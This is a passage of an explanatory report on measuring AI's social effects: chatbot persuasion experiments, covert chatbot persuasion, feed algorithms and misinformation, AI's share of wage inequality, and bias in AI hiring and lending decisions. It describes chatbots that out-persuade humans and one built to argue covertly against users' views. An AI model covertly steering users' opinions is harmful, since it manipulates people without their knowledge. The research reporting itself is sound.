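*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or a chatbot for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

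| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of training in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

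The chatbot's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The experiments concerned opinions about policy, so participants could change their minds without believing anything false. But they seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which suggests that a chatbot using false claims could be persuasive too.

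The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An estimate of AI's influence on an election therefore has to specify how long before the vote the conversations took place.

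The results also depend on the baseline. Among the people who later returned, the AI immediately added 12.9 points per conversation compared with no attempt at persuasion, but only 5.6 points, or 43% as much, compared with a human making the same attempt. The comparison with a human is appropriate for a charity that replaces its canvassers with a chatbot, while the comparison with no persuasion is appropriate for a campaign that could never have afforded to talk to those voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion rather than adding to it.

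### How often people meet a persuasive chatbot

These conversations took place because researchers paid people to have them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In most experiments, researchers ensure that everyone receives the message and measure only whether they accept it.

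*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured both steps. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

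Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. The interval around the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so that effect could have been zero.

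This was partly because basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's service, but 40% of the group still never encountered it, and the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

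But the messages people did receive were also weak. Being in the covert group raised the proportion of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for those who heard the argument because of the experiment, which is about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the covert effect and weak messages reduced it about fivefold, which together account for the tenfold difference. The median covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants with more natural openings for the subject heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

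Timing may account for some of this weakness. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks earlier. The effect was 0.099 among those who had a conversation suited to the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues observed.

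The experiment shows why researchers can't just multiply an effect measured in a survey by the share of people exposed. An open conversation moved opinion by 21 points and 60% of users encountered the subject, so multiplying the two would predict a change of 12.6 points, but the actual estimate was 1 point.

A determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot than the researchers, who told theirs to be subtle and did not train it to persuade. The company would also risk losing customers, because people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers expect smaller effects on subjects where people have firmer opinions, and they note that participants knew they were in a study.

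Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. AI could therefore reduce false beliefs through chatbots even if its social media posts add to them.

### Ranking algorithms as a second route

AI also influences misinformation by selecting which posts people see. A ranking algorithm can spread a falsehood that a person wrote without AI, so a count of AI-generated posts misses this effect. Researchers can measure it by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users.

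For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Users with the new feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

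By this comparison, the algorithms had been reducing people's exposure to untrustworthy content. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election in ways that made untrustworthy news less visible. The comparison might have come out differently with the usual algorithm.

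A newer experiment on X found political effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved toward more conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

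This asymmetry can hide what an algorithm has added. If the algorithm's effects persist after it is turned off, an experiment that turns it off can find no change in people's views, even though the algorithm changed them earlier. Such an experiment shows what a ban would achieve over the next few weeks. To learn what the algorithm has added, researchers need to compare its users with people who never had it, and few such people remain on most platforms.

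In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved them up or down in people's feeds. Showing people more or less of this content changed their feelings toward the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with each user's ordinary ranking.

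We can't convert any of these results directly into a share of misinformation. Dislike of the other party and conservative opinions are not false beliefs, and the experiment that measured political knowledge found no significant effect on it. All three experiments also changed the feeds of only a small number of people. If a platform abandoned its algorithm for everyone, people who write provocative falsehoods to attract attention might write fewer of them, an effect that an experiment on individual users can't detect.

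The ranking algorithm and AI-generated posts can reinforce each other, as in the earlier vaccine example, so separate estimates of their effects shouldn't be added together.

### A worked estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher finds 1,000 misleading posts on a social network, 80 of them AI-generated. Each ordinary post gets 10,000 views, and 1% of those views lead someone to believe the falsehood. Each AI-generated post gets 1.5 times as many views, but each view is 0.9 times as likely to convince someone. People act on one in 50 of the beliefs that ordinary posts cause. They act on one in 100 of the beliefs that AI-generated posts cause, because more of those beliefs are about celebrities.

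| Measure | AI-generated posts | Other posts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 80 | 920 | 8.0% |
| Views | 1,200,000 | 9,200,000 | 11.5% |
| False beliefs | 10,800 | 92,000 | 10.5% |
| Actions | 108 | 1,840 | 5.5% |

AI-generated posts account for 10.5% of the false beliefs, but some of those beliefs might have formed without AI. If people would have made half of the AI-generated posts by other means, with the same reach and power to convince, AI added 5,400 false beliefs, or 5.3% of the total, and its share of the actions falls from 5.5% to 2.8%.

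The 40 posts that people would have made anyway might have been less successful without AI, though. If they had performed like ordinary posts, they would have caused 4,000 false beliefs instead of 5,400, and AI would have added 6,800, or 6.6% of the total. This figure includes the effect of AI making existing falsehoods more popular, which a simple count of displaced posts leaves out.

People's attention is limited, so the estimate also depends on what they would have looked at instead. The 40 additional AI-generated posts received 600,000 views. If a tenth of those views would otherwise have gone to ordinary misleading posts, that tenth would have produced 600 false beliefs. Subtracting these from the 5,400 leaves 4,800, or 4.7% of the total.

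Detection errors can matter more than any of this. If another 80 of the 1,000 posts were AI-generated but went undetected, and they performed like the ones the researcher found, AI-generated posts would account for 20.5% of the false beliefs. If half of that were displacement, AI's added share would be 10.2%. If AI-generated posts were as convincing as others instead of 0.9 times as convincing, the added share would rise only from 5.3% to 5.8%. In this example, another experiment on how convincing AI-generated posts are would improve the estimate much less than better detection or better evidence on what people would have posted without AI. Researchers could get some of that evidence by comparing the output of publishers that adopted AI with that of similar publishers that didn't, before and after the change.

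## Measuring AI's share of earnings inequality

Researchers calculate an attributable fraction by counting cases, such as people who have depression or refuse a vaccine. Inequality has no such cases. A worker on $30,000 a year adds to inequality only because other people earn more or less than she does. Inequality can rise when the highest earners get a raise and everyone else's pay stays the same.

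Technology also changes the pay of people who never use it. If chatbots let small firms do their own bookkeeping, accountants may have to lower their fees whether or not they use chatbots. Some may leave for other office jobs and push down pay there. A labor market may therefore have no unexposed workers to serve as a comparison group.

Economists measure AI's share of earnings inequality by *decomposition*. They estimate what the whole distribution of earnings would have been without AI, then subtract the inequality in that estimate from actual inequality. Most of this research concerns how AI changes the demand for different kinds of work, though AI can also affect pay through hiring systems that treat groups unequally.

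### Decomposing a wage gap

A decomposition starts with a measure of inequality. One common choice is the *log wage gap*, the difference between the natural logarithms of two groups' wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap between graduates and other workers grows from 0.60 to 0.66 over several years, and that it would have reached 0.64 without AI. Then:

- AI's contribution = 0.66 − 0.64 = 0.02
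- share of the increase = 0.02 ÷ 0.06 = 33%
- share of the total = 0.02 ÷ 0.66 = 3%

Graduates earn 93% more than other workers, and without AI they would earn an estimated 90% more, which is a log earnings gap of 0.64. AI accounts for a third of the increase in the gap and 3% of the gap itself. Its share of the increase is very sensitive to the 0.64 estimate. That share would be 50% if the true number were 0.63, and 17% if it were 0.65.

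The choice of measure can even determine whether AI appears to raise or lower inequality. The *90/10 ratio* divides the pay of someone who earns more than 90% of workers by the pay of someone who earns more than only 10% of them. *Labor's share* is the part of national income that goes to workers instead of to the owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. In another invented country, AI has these effects:

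| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at the 10th percentile | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Pay at the 90th percentile | $100,000 | $104,500 |
| 90/10 ratio | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Total pay | $600 billion | $620 billion |
| National income | $1,000 billion | $1,080 billion |
| Labor's share | 60% | 57% |

In this case, AI narrows the earnings gap among workers, but most of the additional income goes to owners. A politician could cite the falling 90/10 ratio as evidence that AI reduces inequality, or labor's falling share of income as evidence that AI increases it.

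### Automation before generative AI

The best-known decomposition of this kind concerns earlier technologies, such as industrial robots and office software. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, attribute between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among groups of workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

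They divided workers into groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over. Then they compared this with how the group's wages had changed. Suppose machines took over 20% of one group's tasks and 5% of another's, and that across all groups, each additional percentage point goes with 1.5 points less wage growth. Automation then accounts for 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 points of the difference between the two groups. If the first group's wages grew 30 points less than the second's, that is 75% of the difference. (These numbers are invented.)

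The method assumes that the two groups' wages would have grown equally without automation, apart from differences the researchers adjust for. That would be false if, for example, unions had also declined fastest in the industries that automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for the decline of unions and found that the relationship remained. Comparing groups also can't show whether automation raised or lowered everyone's wages. They estimated that with a model of the whole economy, in which displaced workers compete for other people's jobs and cheaper production raises demand. The answer depends on the model's assumptions, such as how easily employers can replace one group of workers with another.

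Other economists put more weight on education. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, argues that US wage inequality rose after 1980 because computers increased the demand for graduates while the supply of graduates grew more slowly than it had in the mid-twentieth century. If colleges had expanded faster, the same computers would have widened the wage gap less. The shares due to technology and to education therefore overlap, like those in the vaccine example.

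The 50–70% figure is an estimate for earlier automation, not generative AI. Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, while chatbots can also write reports and code, which are often well-paid tasks. Generative AI could therefore narrow some of the gaps that earlier machines widened. Katz notes that US wage inequality rose until around 2015 and has fallen modestly since, so there is no recent increase to attribute to AI.

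### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence on generative AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how far language models could do or speed up the tasks in each job, and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with that in June 2026.

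Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 89 ÷ 110). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people and had not dismissed more of them.

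The 19% could overstate the number of jobs lost, because AI may also have affected the comparison group. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and AI leads ten people to take an unexposed job instead of an exposed one. Exposed occupations now employ 90 and unexposed ones 110, so the shortfall is 18%, although exposed jobs fell by only 10% and everyone is still working. The actual figures look similar, since total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations, but switching rates would not capture a graduate whose first job was as a shop assistant because no software company would hire her.

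Exposure to AI had little relationship with base pay, but wage data may not show AI's full effect on earnings inequality because they leave out people who have no job. Suppose 100 young people earn $40,000 each and 100 experienced people earn $80,000 each. If AI prevents ten of the young people from finding work, the experienced people still earn twice as much as the young people who have jobs. But average earnings among all 100 young people fall to $36,000, which raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.2. The payroll data also exclude bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations.

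The strongest evidence that AI contributed to the shortfall comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in each occupation use Claude mainly to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly have Claude do the tasks, with no similar decline where they mainly use it for help. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect.

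### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage hiring, and employers can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a central concern in this research is that the occupations most exposed to AI may also be the most sensitive to the state of the economy.

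Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjusted for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
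| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that interest rates affect overall employment but explain almost none of the steeper fall in entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the paper's measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

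Adjusting for education halves the estimate. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared for work, in which case the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. Alternatively, AI may be best at what people learn from courses and textbooks. It would then most affect jobs that require degrees, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data are consistent both with no effect and with one as large as the original estimate.

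The estimate also depends on the starting date. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic because many people in them could work from home. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points by 2026. A researcher who started at the peak might attribute all 30 points to AI, but about 13 of them only reversed the earlier boom. Exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so that month is a more reasonable starting point.

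ADP's clients are also not typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, and differed most on education, health and public administration. A revision to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a similar comparison with another government survey, the Current Population Survey, and found that its later results were compatible with a gap as large as in the payroll data. The decline in young workers' employment is therefore probably real, but its size in the whole economy is uncertain.

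### Workers and firms that use chatbots

An exposure score estimates what AI could do in a job, but many people in exposed jobs don't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected data on actual use in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven exposed occupations including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024.

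Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than those who had neither used them nor received encouragement, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's pay had changed since November 2022, they found no difference, and ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain in pay.

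Young workers' employment had also declined in several of the exposed Danish occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate the most that AI adoption could have contributed:

- share of workplaces that encourage chatbots = 43%
- largest fall in young workers' share of jobs that the data allow at those workplaces = 0.33 percentage points
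- largest overall effect = 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

Young workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points, so AI adoption could explain at most 24% of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction, but a government that wanted to help young people into work might still care about up to a quarter of the decline.

The calculation also leaves out firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline. These firms may not have adopted AI, so a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect. But AI would still be responsible for the lost jobs, because these firms would have kept hiring if nobody had invented chatbots.

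The comparison also misses spillovers that affect users and non-users equally, which Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept". If chatbots lowered the pay of all accountants by 4%, for example, a comparison among accountants would show no effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think that such shared effects were small. The eleven occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of Denmark's total hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. In their labor-market model, AI affects non-users only if it first changes the pay or employment of adopters. The stable share is the most convincing reason because it covers both users and non-users. The other two are weaker because people may not know what they would otherwise have earned, and the model does not cover firms that act on expectations.

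A finding of no effect also has to be compared with the largest effect that was possible. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) addresses this by asking how much of the working day people spend using AI. In one of its calculations, the share of hours spent using AI is only 22% of the share of workers who use it. If 40% of workers use AI, that is about 9% of all hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, and employers respond by cutting the same amount of work, employment falls by 2.2%. A study that can only detect changes of more than 3% would find nothing, even though employers had turned every hour saved into a cut. (The 40%, the quarter and the 3% are invented.)

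The Danish data end 18 months before the American payroll data, so they may not include effects that appeared later. The timing can't fully explain the difference in results, because a large gap had already appeared in the payroll data by 2024. The studies also measure different things. The American study compares occupations, so its estimate includes AI's effects on firms that don't use it, along with anything else that affected those occupations. The Danish study compares people in the same occupation, which removes most of those other influences but also some of AI's effects.

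### Studies that find lower pay

Two studies from 2026 report that AI has already reduced wages. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compares 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on how people use Claude. It estimates that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations with high use, with no detectable change in employment. It puts the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, so the 6.7% appears to describe the level of pay and not its rate of growth.

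The losses were concentrated among low-paid workers, at an estimated 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant loss. If these estimates are correct, AI has widened the wage gap.

There are good reasons to doubt this finding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the reverse, with falling employment and little change in base pay. The high-use group is also small, so the figure for service workers may depend on a few occupations. Pay in high-use and low-use occupations may also have diverged for reasons other than AI. If employers raised pay for cooks and cleaners because of shortages after the pandemic, low-paid desk jobs would have fallen behind even without AI.

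*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports a much larger effect. It estimates that wages in 2023 were about 17.5% lower for each standard-deviation increase in exposure to generative AI, roughly the difference between average and fairly high exposure. Adjusting for other shocks in the same period did not weaken the result.

A fall of 17.5% in the first year is hard to believe as an effect of AI alone. It is more than eight times the largest average effect consistent with the Danish data. However, the two studies make different comparisons, and the Danish one would not detect a fall in pay that AI users and non-users shared. Shocks that the researchers did not measure may explain part of the fall. Even if the estimate is right, the effect on inequality depends on whose pay fell. When exposed workers earn more than average, a cut in their pay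 narrows the earnings gap.

### Smaller gaps within the same job

AI can also help weaker workers catch up with stronger ones. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested what to say. The assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by around 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience performed as well as agents with six months' experience and no assistant. In a separate randomized experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

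A smaller productivity gap may not lead to a smaller pay gap. The Danish workers who reported saving the most time were paid no more for it. AI may also help beginners once they have a job but make it harder for them to get one, and the payroll data show firms hiring fewer of them. A study of people already at work would measure the gain but miss the drop in hiring.

Pay can become more equal within each job and less equal overall. Economists often measure inequality by the variance of log pay, which has two parts:

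- total variance = average variance within jobs + variance between the jobs' average pay

Suppose AI lowers the variance in earnings within jobs from 0.20 to 0.18 by helping beginners catch up, and raises the variance between jobs from 0.10 to 0.13 by increasing pay in some jobs and reducing it in others. Total variance rises from 0.30 to 0.31. A study of customer-support agents could correctly report that AI made their pay more equal, but it would not measure the change between jobs.

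Neither part includes income from capital, such as profits and dividends. Leigh expects the owners of capital to gain the most from AI, because automation raises the return on wealth and a few companies that own the leading models could charge the rest of the economy for using them. The wage studies can't test this prediction. To test it, researchers would need to estimate how much lower profits would be without AI and find out who owns the shares.

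## Measuring what an algorithm adds to existing discrimination

AI can also increase inequality through decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job interview, a mortgage or an urgent heart test. People discriminated in such decisions long before AI, so the added harm depends on how an algorithm's decisions differ from the ones people would have made.

Suppose an employer uses an algorithm to choose which applicants to interview. The men and women who apply are equally qualified. The algorithm learned from old hiring records, but today's human screeners are fairer than their predecessors.

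| Source of the decisions | Men called back | Women called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's output | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| Training data | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Today's human screeners | 30% | 24% | 6 points |

The algorithm is less biased than its training data but more biased than the people it replaces, so it adds 2 points to the gap among the applicants it screens. The right baseline for the added harm is the process that the algorithm replaces, as in the MARIA method. Someone who looked only at the algorithm's output would attribute all 8 points of the gap to AI, while comparing the output with the training data would suggest that AI had reduced discrimination.

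### Bias amplification

Computer scientists often compare a system with its training data anyway, because they usually have that data and rarely know what people would have decided. If the output is more biased than the data, they call this *bias amplification*.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a measure of it for software that labels photographs with an activity and the gender of the person doing it. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84% in the software's labels for new ones. The measure has two steps:

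- bias score = photographs of an activity with one gender ÷ photographs of it with either gender
- mean bias amplification = average of (bias score in the output − bias score in the training data)

For each activity, the calculation uses the gender that appears in more than half of the training photographs. The amplification for cooking is therefore 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18. The average amplification across all activities was 0.05.

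*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identified three flaws in this measure. One is that it doesn't account for how common each group is. In one collection of photographs, men were 71% of the people but only 56% of the people in photographs with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The measure counted ovens as associated with men because 56% is more than half. When the software exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure therefore showed a fall in bias.

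The measure also overlooks changes in negative associations, such as a group with few callbacks getting even fewer. And it mixes errors in detecting objects with errors in labelling gender, so it doesn't show which kind occurred. Men's share of the photographs with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the output because the software labelled too many people with keyboards as men, even though it found too few keyboards in photographs of men.

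Their corrected measure keeps the two directions apart. For the effect of a person's group on a decision, it is:

- change for a group = rate of positive decisions in the output − rate in the training data
- directional bias amplification = average over groups of the change, with its sign reversed for groups that have a negative association with the decision

In the hiring example, the men's rate does not change and the women's rises by 2 points, which counts as −2, so the average is −1 point. With two groups and one decision, the result is always half the change in the gap, here (8 − 10) ÷ 2 = −1.

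A system that copies discriminatory data perfectly has no bias amplification. Wang and Russakovsky found almost none in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, although it wrongly labelled people as high risk at very different rates in two racial groups. Bias amplification can measure the added harm only if the training data match what people would decide now, and even then the corrected formula halves the gap.

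### When the algorithm screens only some applicants

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the employer sends a random 40% of each group to the algorithm and the rest to human screeners.

- overall gap = 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 points
- added by AI = 6.8 − 6 = 0.8 points

Women lose 680 callbacks to the gap, compared with 600 if people had screened everyone. AI therefore added 80, or 12% of the total. The algorithm's decisions account for 320 of the 680 lost callbacks, but 240 of those are displacement, because human screeners would have caused the same loss.

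If the algorithm had a gap of 4 points instead of 8, the overall gap would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 points, and AI would have reduced it by 0.8 points.

A change in the gap doesn't show whether women are better off. If the algorithm called back 40% of men and 32% of women, its gap would still be 8 points, but more women would get interviews than with human screeners. An employer can also narrow the gap by calling back fewer men, which helps no women. A report should therefore give each group's rate as well as the difference.

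### Hiring studies with a human comparison

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of an experiment on human employers. In the original, economists sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and applicants with distinctively white names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. Three of the models show the range of results:

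| Decision-maker | Advantage for white names | Difference from human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Human employers | 1.6 points | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 points | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.1 points | −1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.0 points | −4.6 |

Llama's gap is almost twice as large as people's but favors Black applicants, so the −4.6 doesn't mean that Llama discriminates less than people do. If discrimination against either group is a harm, the comparison should use the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, and by that measure Llama adds 1.4 points.

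None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favored white names. The comparison with people is indirect, though, because the models evaluated different applications and had little information about each job beyond its title, employer and location.

A Danish study comes closer to comparing people and AI at the same task. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of CVs for people to contact about each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has also given them a list of candidates, which they can ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analyzed 58,765 vacancies.

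| Process | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| The AI's top candidates, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.85 |

Replacing the recruiters with this system would probably have widened the gap, while giving it to them as an aid may have narrowed it. The evidence for the narrowing is weaker, because recruiters chose when to look at the list. The AI's own ratio was slightly higher for the vacancies where they looked than for all vacancies, so some of the improvement may come from differences between the jobs. The ratios also don't adjust for how well each candidate suited the vacancy, so 0.81 does not by itself show that recruiters discriminated.

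Random assignment avoids the first of these problems. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment in which applicants interviewed by an AI agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the company randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Jabarian says that applicants reported half as much gender discrimination with the AI interviewer. Their perceptions may differ from the actual gap in offers, which researchers could measure by comparing men's and women's offers in each group.

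An average gap also doesn't measure the harm that can arise when many employers use similar models. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same algorithm, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten, even though each employer's rejection rate and average gap stay the same.

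*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested for this effect in ten language models, before and after the training that makes a raw model follow instructions. After training, the models agreed with one another more, and the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The share after training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age, mainly because of bias against older applicants. Bone and colleagues note that discrimination by human employers varies widely between companies, which gives a rejected applicant a better chance elsewhere. But they did not measure how often human employers all reject the same person, so the increase is relative to raw models, not to human employers.

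### Lending and health care

In lending, it is easy to mistakenly compare figures that measure different things. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small language models two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications. The applicant's finances were the same in both, but one version described the actual neighborhood, which had a large minority population, and the other described a nearby, mostly white neighborhood with similar income. Three of the models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

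In 2023, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, a gap of 10.8 points. Subtracting this gap from 20.6 would not give the harm that AI adds, because the gap includes differences in applicants' finances, which the experiment held constant, and concerns applicants' own race instead of their neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used only applications that lenders had denied, so the lenders' denial rate in the sample was 100%. Researchers could estimate the added harm by giving the same pairs of applications to loan officers.

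*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) reports larger racial gaps in language models' decisions than in historical lending data, where minority borrowers pay about 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points more in interest. In the simplest test, however, the models were given little information about an applicant except race and credit score. A model with a full application might rely less on race, and Cook and Kazinnik describe their set-up as a deliberate worst case.

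A small medical trial measured human decisions directly. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman performing the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care, then could change their answers after getting advice from GPT-4.

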